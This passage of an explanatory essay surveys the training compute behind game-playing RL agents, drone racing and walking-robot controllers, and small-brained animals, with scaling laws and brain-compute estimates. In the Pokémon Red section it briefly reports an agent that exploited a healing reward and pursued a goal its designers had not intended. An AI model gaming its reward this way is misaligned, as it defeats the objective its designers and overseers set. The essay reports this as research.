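Some of the spread comes from the games. In a long game, many actions come between a good decision and the reward, so it's hard to tell which of them deserves the credit. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this effect with an artificial task. An agent labels handwritten digits and gets a reward at once for each correct label, but the training procedure also credits earlier labels, which had nothing to do with it. The horizon, h, sets how far back the credit goes. The number of attempts an agent needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly in a straight line:

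attempts ≈ a + b × h

The constants a and b depend on the size of the network. Once the horizon is long, doubling it roughly doubles the training needed. Unlike the digit task, real games require exploration. Hilton and colleagues estimated that, to use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of Dota 2 as on the digit task with the shortest horizon.

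Game length can't be the whole explanation, since the Generals.io agent's practice games lasted about 730 turns and it still took little compute to train. The amount of hidden information also matters. In Texas hold'em, the kind of poker Pluribus plays, an opponent can have only 1,326 hands, few enough for a program to reason about all of them. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the paper on DeepNash, concluded that existing search methods couldn't handle that many, so DeepNash learned from self-play alone.

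Hidden information can also make self-play cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another. Sokota and colleagues reduced this problem by making large updates early in training and small ones later, while penalizing the network for becoming too predictable too soon.

Larger boards have more positions and more possible moves. In Hex, players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones found that each one-cell increase in board width, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

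Two agents for the same game can still differ greatly in training cost, and the difference must then come from the method. The Stratego agent Ataraxos used about 1/500 of DeepNash's compute cost, 1/30 of its practice games and 1/100 of its training examples, and it played far better. The 1/500 figure is approximate because Sokota and colleagues based DeepNash's cost on its lead developer's recollection that training took two to three months. But even if it is off by a factor of several, the cost of training a strong Stratego player fell by a factor of a hundred or more in about three years.

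Part of the saving came from a simulator that runs millions of moves per second on a GPU. Another part came from skipping moves the agent could learn little from, such as those in games one side has already won. Skipping these moves cut the time per round of Ataraxos's training by a factor of about 2.5, and the agent also learned more from each game. Wu reported that KataGo, which plays Go, similarly reduced computation 50-fold relative to comparable methods.

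Simpler training may save compute too. AlphaStar learned in a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. OpenAI Five trained against past versions of itself, with extra rewards that its designers chose by hand. The Generals.io agent used none of these methods, but it plays a much simpler game, so its success doesn't prove that AlphaStar could have done well without the league.

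A FLOP count also leaves out the work of specifying the goal. In Pokémon Red, a single-player adventure game, the player explores a large map, fights battles and completes quests. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the agent for quest events, new places, healing and higher levels, because an untrained agent would never get far enough to be rewarded for winning.

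The agent was very sensitive to the balance between these rewards. Without the reward for new places, it reached none of the milestones. When the researchers made that reward ten times larger, the agent wandered the map, avoided battles and rarely beat the first major opponent. Agents that started with one particular creature learned to exploit the healing reward, pursuing a goal the designers hadn't intended, and never reached the game's next city. A later project built a policy for the game with only about 5 million parameters (*RL Algorithm and Policy*) and trained it on four machines with one consumer GPU each (*Actually Coding the RL System*).

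### How playing strength grows with compute

Different agents vary in more than compute, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Scaling experiments isolate it better because they train many agents on one game with one method and vary only the size of the network and the length of training.

Jones trained about 200 Hex networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He set perfect play at zero Elo, so weaker players have negative ratings. The best rating for a given amount of compute followed a simple rule over most of its range:

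Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430n − 4,400

C is training compute in FLOP and n is the width of the board. Ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, until the agent plays perfectly. For the 9 × 9 board, the formula reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train the racing drone controller Swift. Jones's fastest agent got almost that far in about three hours on one gaming GPU.

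The formula also shows how quickly the compute needed for perfect play grows with board size. If the same pattern continued to a 19 × 19 board, the size used for Go, perfect Hex would take around 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than any agent in the table took. That is a long extrapolation from a 9 × 9 board, and an agent doesn't have to play perfectly to beat every human.

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady gain in Elo for each tenfold increase in compute means that strength grows as a power of compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write the expected score of agent i against agent j, counting a draw as half a win, as:

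E = 1 / (1 + (C_j / C_i)^α)

The exponent α says how much an advantage in compute is worth. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of getting five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. A player has at most 7 options per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, yet α was 0.55 in both. They calculated that Jones's Hex results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3. The exponents imply these expected scores:

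| Game | α | Score with twice the opponent's compute | Score with ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

Neumann and Gros don't know why the same increase in compute improves play so much more in Hex. The reason may be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. They also measured how playing strength grows with network size when compute is plentiful, and found exponents of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. Dividing the compute exponent by the size exponent gives about 0.62, the exponent for how the best network size grows with compute. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about four times as large.

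By that rule, AlphaGo Zero's network was too small for its compute budget, perhaps by a hundred times, though Neumann and Gros warn that the rule may not apply to Go. A follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), found similar power laws in Checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, although not always over the whole range.

Agents that play alone have no opponents and so no Elo rating, and their points may rise unevenly. In a shooting game, for example, getting from 15 points to 20 may take little extra skill. Hilton and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring performance in compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance", I, is the least compute with which any network in the same family could have reached its score. They found that:

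I^(−β) ≈ (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other letters are constants fitted to each game. When one of the two terms is much larger than the other, it limits performance, and increasing the resource in the smaller term hardly helps. The best network size grew in proportion to compute raised to a power of 0.40 to 0.65 in simple video games and about 0.76 in Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues caution against relying on the exact values because they didn't tune training separately for each compute budget.

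One of the video games, CoinRun, has a natural measure of skill because the agent either gets the coin or doesn't. The ratio of failures to successes fell as compute increased, scaling as compute to the power of −0.40 on the easy setting and −0.48 on the hard one. With ten times the compute, an agent that failed once for every ten successes on the easy setting would fail about once for every 25 successes.

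Extra compute during play can replace some of the compute for training. On the 9 × 9 Hex board, Jones found that an agent with ten times the training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search per move to play equally well. A developer under a training cap could train an agent less and have it search more, at least in games where search works.

### What compute buys once an agent is trying to win

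All the agents on any one of Jones's curves were trained on the same reward, and they differ in how well they play. Strength rises smoothly from the weak agents to the perfect ones, with no jump that might mark the point where an agent acquired its goal. This is consistent with the suggestion that most of AlphaStar's compute went into improving its skill.

But a network needs some training compute before it pursues anything, because at first it moves at random. In Hex, the minimum compute needed to improve on random play grew about fourfold with each step in board width, compared with sevenfold for perfect play. The first signs of purposeful play therefore take about 4,000 times as much compute on a 9 × 9 board as on a 3 × 3 board, and perfect play takes about 120,000 times as much. So goal pursuit does require more compute in a larger domain, but the requirement grows more slowly than it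 does for mastery. Beating a random player also takes some skill, so even this comparison doesn't completely separate goal pursuit from skill.

Training compute improves an agent only at the game it trains on, unless developers train it on many games at once. Even in that game, the agent can have weaknesses. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs by training opponents to exploit their mistakes.

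The low prices also depend on fast, accurate simulators. Ataraxos could play 163 million games of Stratego during training only because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and very fast. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that have such simulators. Hilton and colleagues roughly estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of one-on-one Dota 2 to learn the most their method could learn from 5 billion interactions. The method would be using 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as the person. Where each attempt takes real time or can break something, an agent that learns this slowly may be impractical to train even if the computation costs almost nothing.

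## What drone and walking-robot controllers cost to train

A drone that learned to race by trial and error in the real world would repeatedly crash and break its airframe. Developers therefore train the controller in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and then load it onto the real machine. They still have to make sure that what it learned works on real hardware.

### From camera to motors

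Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe a racing drone that carries one camera, a set of motion sensors and its own computers. No outside system tells it where it is. In flight it repeats four steps:

1. The camera takes 90 images a second. A neural network picks out the pixels that belong to the square racing gates, and geometry software finds the gates' corners.
2. The software has a map of the gates and knows their size, so it can calculate the drone's position from the corners. It combines this with the motion sensors' readings of acceleration and rotation.
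3. The result is a list of 24 numbers, which includes the drone's position relative to the next gate, its velocity, its tilt, the speeds of its motors and the position of the gate after that.
4. A second, much simpler network turns the list into four motor commands, 500 times a second.

That second network is the policy. It has three layers of 64 units, which gives the following number of parameters:

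(24 × 64 + 64) + 2 × (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 4 + 4) = 10,180

Each decision takes about two operations per parameter, so the policy performs around 10 million operations a second. A 480 MHz microcontroller can handle that easily. The vision software needs a separate computer with a GPU.

Swift has a similar design. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) gave it a policy with 31 inputs and two layers of 128 units, for a total of 21,124 parameters. The policy outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a conventional controller converts into motor commands.

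### Learning in a simulator

The simulator is a set of equations for how the motors respond, how much lift the propellers produce and how the air slows the drone down. After each command, it calculates where the drone will be a fraction of a second later. Swift's reward at each step is:

r = λ × (d_before − d_after) + r_view + r_smooth − r_crash

Here d is the distance to the center of the next gate and λ is a weight the designers chose. The next two terms reward keeping the gate in the camera's view and flying smoothly. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the attempt. Swift trained with 100 simulated drones at once, for 100 million steps in total.

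Designers sometimes discover only on real hardware that they left something out of the reward. One early MonoRace policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power, which made them overheat. The team then added a penalty for abrupt changes.

### Getting the policy to work on a real drone

No simulator matches a real drone exactly, and a policy can come to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. To reduce this risk, the MonoRace team randomized the drone's drag, motor response and other physical properties at the start of each simulated attempt, by up to 40 or 50% for most of its policies. A policy that flies well across these variations has a good chance of flying well on the real drone. But it also has to fly cautiously enough for the least agile drone in the range, and the team's fastest policy trained with less randomization of several properties.

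Kaufmann and colleagues measured the simulator's errors instead. They flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while motion-capture cameras tracked it, compared its movements with the simulator's predictions, and added the differences to the simulator. Swift then trained for another 20 million steps. In their simulated tests with realistic errors, a policy that relied on randomization couldn't finish a lap. MonoRace's later success suggests the problem was with that policy rather than with randomization in general.

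For less demanding flight, a decent simulator may be enough. *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2023) trained a policy to fly a 27-gram drone to any chosen position without randomizing the drone's properties, though training did include sensor noise and random pushes. The policy also received a record of its recent commands, because the motors take time to respond.

### Counting Swift's operations

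Training Swift's policy took 50 minutes on a workstation with one RTX 3090, a gaming GPU. The rule of six operations per parameter gives the arithmetic for one pass over the data:

6 × 21,124 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP

This figure is too low for the whole run, because training also used a second network to estimate how well the drone was doing, and the learning method normally goes over each batch of data several times. With two networks of this size and ten passes, the total would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

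Epoch AI's figure of 5.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP is about 200 times higher, probably because it measures how much computation the hardware could have done. An RTX 3090 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 50 minutes, and half of that is almost exactly Epoch's figure. The actual computation would be lower because networks this small can't keep a GPU busy and the simulator also takes time. If this explanation is right, the gap between Swift and the language models is even larger than in Epoch's table.

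Other controllers took less time to train. The policy in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) trained for ten minutes on a standard workstation and then outraced three champion pilots, although a motion-capture system gave it nearly perfect information about the drone's position. In *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, Eschmann and colleagues produced a policy that could fly fairly reliably after 18 seconds of training on a 2020 MacBook Pro. They report that a 2019 controller with similarly low-level control took 30 hours, 6,000 times as long, though on different hardware.

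### Walking robots and drones that adapt

Walking robots must also handle ground that may be steep, soft or slippery in ways they can't measure before stepping on it. One widely used solution is to train two policies. The first, called the teacher, learns to walk using information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact shape of the terrain. The second, called the student, learns to copy the teacher's actions using only a short history of readings from the robot's own body, from which it can infer a good deal about the ground.

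Walking controllers can also be quick to train. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single workstation GPU. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty minutes for uneven ground, and the controllers worked on the real robot.

*Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters* (2022) adapted for drones a method that walking robots had used to estimate things like friction. The method estimates a drone's weight and motor strength by comparing recent commands with the sensor readings that followed.

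In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) took this further with a policy of only 2,084 parameters. They simulated 1,000 different quadrotors (drones with four propellers) and trained a teacher policy for each. The small policy, the student, then flew all of them and was trained to match the commands each drone's teacher would have given. The student's inputs don't identify the drone, so it has to infer which one it is flying from how the drone responds, using a memory of 16 numbers. A linear formula could accurately predict the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from that memory (R² = 0.95).

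The finished policy flew ten real quadrotors weighing 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one of them, it followed a figure-eight with an average error of 0.19 meters, compared with 0.17 meters for a policy trained only for that drone. It did worse on a simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, since the highest ratio in training was 5. It kept that drone under control but made substantial errors in height.

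Each teacher took 31 minutes on one processor core, so all 1,000 took about 34 hours on a 16-core laptop. Training the student took another 1.9 hours. If each core performed 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is generous, the teachers' total was:

1,000 × 31 × 60 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

| Controller | Job | Parameters | Training time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Fly in Seconds* | Fly one drone to a position | — | 18 seconds, laptop | 2 × 10¹³, if the laptop did 10¹² FLOP/s |
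| Swift | Race on one track | 21,124 | 50 minutes, one GPU | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ (networks only) to 5.3 × 10¹⁶ (Epoch AI) |
| MonoRace | Race on one track | 10,180 | — | — |
| RAPTOR | Fly many drones to a position | 2,084 | 36 hours, laptop | 2 × 10¹⁷, including the student |

RAPTOR took the most training compute of these controllers, but still less than a billionth of Grok 4's. It took the most because it was trained to cover many different drones, and training 1,000 teachers took 1,000 times as long as training one. This breadth is modest, though, because every drone has four propellers and the same job.

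### Why so little compute is enough

The policy gets a short list of numbers that contains nearly everything it needs. Vision software recognizes the gates, so the policy doesn't have to learn what they look like. Short lists allow small networks, which are quick to train and run. The policy trained in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues, 2017) took 7 millionths of a second per decision and could steady a drone thrown into the air upside down.

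Practice in simulation also takes very little compute. A few equations describe a drone's flight well, and the simulator that Eschmann and colleagues built can run about five months of flight per second on a laptop GPU. Nobody has equations like these for how a customer will react to an email.

Swift also gets feedback quickly, because its reward changes with every small movement toward or away from the gate. Training therefore avoids the long delays between action and reward that make some games take a lot of compute to learn.

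Swift can favor long-term results even though its feedback is quick. On the split-S, a dive through two gates stacked one above the other, human pilots were faster at the beginning and end, but Swift was faster overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimizes over a longer stretch of track than pilots do, since pilots plan at most about one gate ahead. If they are right, a network with 21,000 parameters trades a loss now for a larger gain later, which is a good example of agency in a very small system.

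### Where the controllers win and fail

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. The policy receives no information about the opponent, so it can't steer around the other drone. It also can't slow down when it has a safe lead, as human pilots do.

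The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi allowed less help than Swift had. The organizers supplied the drones, permitted a single camera and banned outside tracking. The MonoRace drone flew two laps of an 11-gate track in 16.56 seconds, reached 100 km/h and won a knockout tournament against three human world champions. The knockout wins alone are weak evidence of who was faster, because the official results list no finishing time for the human in any of those three heats, and none for the drone in the final. The recorded times are better evidence. The best human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, compared with the drone's 16.56. In a separate race among four autonomous drones, the MonoRace drone flew into another team's drone because it couldn't detect other drones, and it came third.

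Swift's vision software also depends on the track looking as it did in training, and can fail when the lighting changes. MonoRace relies on rectangular gates, while people adapt to other shapes without practice. Hard turns and vibration also pushed MonoRace's motion sensor past its limit, and the false readings caused several crashes before the team added software to replace those readings with predictions.

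Racing policies also tend to fit one track so closely that a new track means retraining, as Eschmann and colleagues point out. But the policy in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Steinweg and colleagues, 2021) received only the gates' positions relative to the drone, and it could adjust its path when the track changed. Even where retraining is necessary, it can be quick. Swift's first round of training took less than an hour. People who can supply a new map can therefore prepare a drone for a new track quickly, but the drone can't do this by itself.

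### What the designers supply

A FLOP count leaves out most of what it took to build Swift. Its designers supplied the map of the track, the gate detector, the software that estimates the drone's position, and models of the propellers, air resistance and battery fitted to flight data. They also needed a hall with motion-capture cameras, and they chose the goal, the reward and how to weight the reward's terms. Combining perception and control in one network would remove some of these parts, but *E2E-Fly* (2026) notes that developers of such systems still have to choose a simulator and a learning algorithm and design an effective reward.

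The MonoRace team continued training during the competition, producing several policies with different rewards and amounts of randomization and comparing how fast and how reliably they flew. After a crash or repair, the camera often pointed in a slightly different direction, so the team would fly a lap with one of the safer policies and recalculate the camera's angle from the recorded images.

Better engineering seems to explain much of the progress in this field. The fastest drone at the first autonomous race, in 2016, flew at 0.6 meters per second. *AlphaPilot*, a paper on a 2019 competition, still described autonomous drones as far behind human pilots in speed, versatility and robustness. By 2025 the top speed was 28 meters per second, and the policy that reached it had about half as many parameters as Swift's.

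Some of this engineering replaces compute, since a policy that had to learn to see and to estimate its own position would presumably need more training. The engineering takes much less work to copy than to do the first time. Eschmann and colleagues have published the code for both of their projects, and anyone with a suitable quadrotor can download the RAPTOR policy without training anything. A different job, such as following a moving object through a forest, would still require somebody to provide new sensors, a new simulator and a new reward.

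## Goal pursuit in animals with small brains

A bumblebee has about one million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, yet it can find its way through a forest, which a racing drone can't do on its own. Animals with even fewer neurons look for food, navigate, learn from experience and keep going when something gets in their way. If each neuron does only a modest amount of computation, pursuing goals apparently doesn't need much computation.

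This argument depends on whether these animals choose actions for their effect on a goal or only react to their immediate surroundings. It also concerns the computation a finished brain performs, while a training compute cap limits the computation used to produce a system.

### What small brains can do

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, or connections between them. It finds food by smell, turning more often when the smell weakens and crawling on when it strengthens. It can also learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. Its search for food is a very simple form of goal pursuit, since a short rule describes most of it.

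The smallest insects have about 10,000 brain cells or fewer, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, but they still fly, mate and search for hosts to lay their eggs in. A fruit fly has around 140,000 neurons. Researchers have used radar to track every flight that some bumblebee workers made outside the nest. *The frontiers of insect cognition* (Perry, Barron and Chittka, 2017) describes one bee that visited a single patch of flowers for six days, then switched to another that it had not visited since its first exploratory flight nine days earlier.

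Laboratory tasks give better evidence about goals, because researchers can choose problems that bees don't meet in nature. Loukola, Perry and colleagues taught bees where a small ball belonged (*Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, 2017). They then moved the ball and rewarded a bee only if it brought the ball back. Bees that watched a live bee or a model bee do this learned more efficiently than bees that saw a magnet move the ball or saw no demonstration.

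The observers also improved on what they had seen. Their demonstrators had moved a ball a long way, but the observers used the ball closest to the target, even if it was a different color. A bee that was only copying would have chosen the same ball as its demonstrator. The movement may be less foreign to bees than it looks, because they also drag nesting material backward, as the bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson points out in Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*.

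Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* describes a 2026 experiment in which bees had to work out how to reach sugar without being shown. The chamber was too low for a bee to hover beneath the sugar-filled artificial flower that hung from its ceiling. To drink, a bee had to roll a Styrofoam ball into the right pit in the floor and climb on top. The bees knew only that the flower contained sugar and that the ball could move. Sixteen of the 22 bees succeeded. A few bees ignored the ball and tried to drink while hanging from the ceiling. The researchers couldn't count that as a success, but it is also evidence that the bees were trying to get the sugar.

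Bees do much worse when the first step toward a reward brings nothing by itself. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a puzzle box with sugar solution under a clear lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one, which turned the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) found that some bees worked out how to open a one-step box unaided.

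Even bees in training wouldn't touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. The designers of the Pokémon Red agent used intermediate rewards for the same reason. Once some bees could open the box, 5 of the 15 bees that foraged alongside them also learned, without ever getting a reward for the first step. The five that learned had all watched bees open the box in one continuous movement. None of the five bees that saw it opened with two separate pushes learned, but with so few bees this could be chance.

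Jumping spiders provide the best evidence of planning. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which a spider of the genus *Portia* started on top of a tower, from which it could see two paths. One led to lures made from prey spiders and the other to dead leaves. Water surrounded the platform, and *Portia* avoids getting wet, so the spider had to climb down and walk away from the lures to reach the path that led to them.

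Researchers tested 15 species of jumping spider in a similar arrangement. At the base of the tower the spiders could no longer see or smell the prey, but *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that the great majority chose the correct route, and that the result was statistically significant for every species. A spider that only moved toward visible prey couldn't have done this.

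### Simple tricks and rigid behavior

These animals may be using simpler methods than their behavior suggests. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* describes research in which bees were given a task meant to test a spatial concept. They solved it by scanning the images piece by piece, without necessarily comparing them under an abstract rule. If bees do use such shortcuts, that strengthens in one way the argument that goal pursuit needs little computation, because a machine could use them too. But a shortcut may fail when the situation changes, and an animal that keeps using it after it fails isn't choosing its actions for their effect.

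The standard example of such failure is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect the nest. If someone moves the cricket a few centimeters while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the nest again. In the popular version, she repeats this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous as evidence that apparently intelligent behavior can be mindless.

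In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879, and found that later writers had left out the results that didn't fit. Fabre had seen wasps from another colony stop inspecting after two or three repetitions and drag the cricket straight in. Later experiments also had mixed results. Other wasps keep several hidden nests at once and, as Perry and colleagues note, remember how well and how recently they stocked each one.

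Keijzer's criticism removes the most famous evidence of rigidity, but the puzzle box provides better-documented evidence. During training, bees that had learned to push the red tab for a reward kept pushing it when it was blocked and eventually gave up. Even after they had learned the whole solution, they often tried the red tab first. This looks like real but limited agency. The bees pursue the sugar, but they strongly tend to repeat actions that were rewarded before.

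### What larger brains add

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are Bigger Brains Better?*, think large animals have large brains partly because they need larger neurons for basic physical reasons. Large brains also contain more copies of the same circuits, which make the senses more precise, add detail to perception, let the brain process more things in parallel and increase storage. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, Chittka compares bigger brains to bigger hard drives. Chittka and Niven doubt that the extra copies produce the new kinds of behavior that people often associate with big brains. They think the way a brain is divided into parts and connected may matter more.

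One experiment shows the difference that parallel processing makes. When researchers flashed images for 25 milliseconds, bees could pick out a diagonal bar but couldn't tell a circle from a spider shape. They could tell the two shapes apart only if the image stayed up long enough for them to scan it. Primates can take in the important details of a scene at a glance, while bees need more time to solve the same problem.

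Applied to AI, this view would mean that more computation mainly adds skill and stored knowledge, and that agency appears early. The evidence is mixed, though. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* found that bees with larger brains learn better. It also notes that brain tissue takes a great deal of energy to maintain and that brain size varies a lot among animals of the same body size. The extra tissue presumably benefits the animals that have it.

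Perry and colleagues go further than Chittka and Niven and write that "the task that requires a large brain remains to be discovered." But they accept that apes and crows have some abilities with no insect equivalent. They argue that nobody knows which circuits those abilities need, so nobody can tell whether insects lack them because their brains are too small or because they never had a use for them.

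### Converting a brain to FLOP/s

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares several ways to estimate how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. The most common one counts spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send each other:

FLOP/s ≈ synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

For the first two inputs, *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* quotes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in the human brain and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying them gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough for the whole brain, which implies 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse.

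A bumblebee estimate requires a guess about its synapses. Fruit flies have about 360 per neuron and humans have at least 1,000. If bumblebees also have 1,000, their million neurons have 10⁹ synapses. With the human values for the other inputs, the range is:

Low: 10⁹ × 0.1 × 1 = 10⁸ FLOP/s

High: 10⁹ × 1 × 100 = 10¹¹ FLOP/s

The same calculation gives these figures for the other animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Computation (FLOP/s) |
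|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 7,000 | 7 × 10² to 7 × 10⁵ |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁶ to 5 × 10⁹ |
| Bumblebee | 1 million | 10⁹ (assumed) | 10⁸ to 10¹¹ |
| Human | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

An RTX 3090, the gaming GPU used to train Swift, can perform 360 times as many operations per second as the highest estimate for a bumblebee. The policy that flies the MonoRace drone uses about 10⁷ operations per second, which is within the range for a fruit fly.

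The human firing rates may not apply to insects. If a bumblebee's neurons fired ten times as often, the top of its range would be 10¹² FLOP/s, which is still small. The method fits the worm least well, because most of its neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes.

A larger uncertainty is how much of a neuron's chemistry matters. Some researchers think a faithful model would have to include far more of it than the spikes, and Carlsmith stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. He puts the probability that matching the human brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. Even that pessimistic figure, scaled down by the number of neurons, gives about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a bumblebee, or roughly 330 of those GPUs.

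Carlsmith's figures describe hardware that would be enough with the right software, which nobody has for any of these animals. Scientists published the fruit fly's complete wiring diagram in 2024, but by the standard in Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a real simulation would have to react to a poke or a light as a live animal would and keep behaving like one over time. Almost any computer can supply the computation a worm's brain needs, yet by 2025 the best worm models reproduced only specific behaviors, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*. A summary of that report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

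### Evolution as a training run

A bee learns during its life, and that learning takes little computation. One bumblebee in the radar study foraged for 12 days, or about a million seconds. At 10⁸ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s, its brain performed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, which is close to the range of estimates for training Swift, although Swift's network, unlike a bee's brain, started out random.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that most insect behavior is innate, and notes that spiders are born ready to hunt. It describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an individual learns during its lifetime. In the outer loop, natural selection favors genomes that build more successful brains, with the number of offspring as the reward. Training an artificial network from scratch has to accomplish what both loops do, so a fair comparison with animals would have to include the computation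 evolution did to produce the genome.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studied when transformative AI might arrive, made a well-known estimate of that computation. She multiplied the time since the first animals with neurons by the amount of computation going on in all nervous systems at once. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her inputs. About 10¹⁶ seconds have passed, and 10²⁰ to 10²² nematodes (the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*) are alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s. With the middle figure for the population:

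10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

That is 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. If producing a goal-pursuing system took this much compute, no developer could afford one and a compute cap would be unnecessary.

The estimate is much too high as a guide to how much compute developers need, and Cotra meant it as an upper bound. Natural selection searches slowly because an animal's whole life produces one noisy result, its number of offspring, while ordinary neural network training calculates how every parameter should change after each batch of data. Natural selection also had to produce digestion, immune systems and wings. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms that the estimate is too high, including this inefficiency, and others that it is too low. It could be too low partly because it counts only brains. Sempere points out that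 anyone repeating the process on a computer would also have to simulate the environment, and a meadow full of predators and flowers is far harder to simulate than a race track.

Cotra's method also can't separate the compute needed for agency from the compute needed for general intelligence. Bees appeared about 120 million years ago, when roughly four-fifths of the time since the first neurons had already passed. Counting only the computation up to that point gives about 8 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for a bee, compared with 10⁴¹ for a human. Few people would conclude that a bee is 80% as hard to produce as a human. The two figures are close because most of the computation counted took place in worms, which were abundant throughout the period.

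### How much the genome passes on

Zador's work suggests a reply to the objection about evolution. Whatever natural selection discovered had to fit into a small genome, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. The human genome can hold at most about one gigabyte. Listing the target of every connection in a human brain would take about 37 bits per synapse, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is hundreds of thousands of times more than the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring a brain, such as repeating one circuit many times.

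The same arithmetic works for smaller animals, at two bits per letter of the genome:

| Animal | Bits needed to list every connection | Bits in the genome |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 6 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Fruit fly | 9 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Bumblebee | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Human | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁹ |

A bumblebee's genome holds about 60 megabytes, as much as a neural network with 15 million 32-bit parameters. The agent that beat the best human players of Generals.io is that size. Much of the genome goes toward building the bee's body rather than its brain. So a bee's innate competence is compact, and its ancestors can't have passed on anything close to all of their experience.

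The reply is weakest for the animals with the fewest neurons. A worm's genome could store its entire wiring diagram thousands of times over, and Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Natural selection could have tuned each connection separately. The fruit fly's genome is too small to store its wiring diagram, but only by about a factor of two, and this gap may disappear because many of the fly's synapses connect the same pairs of neurons.

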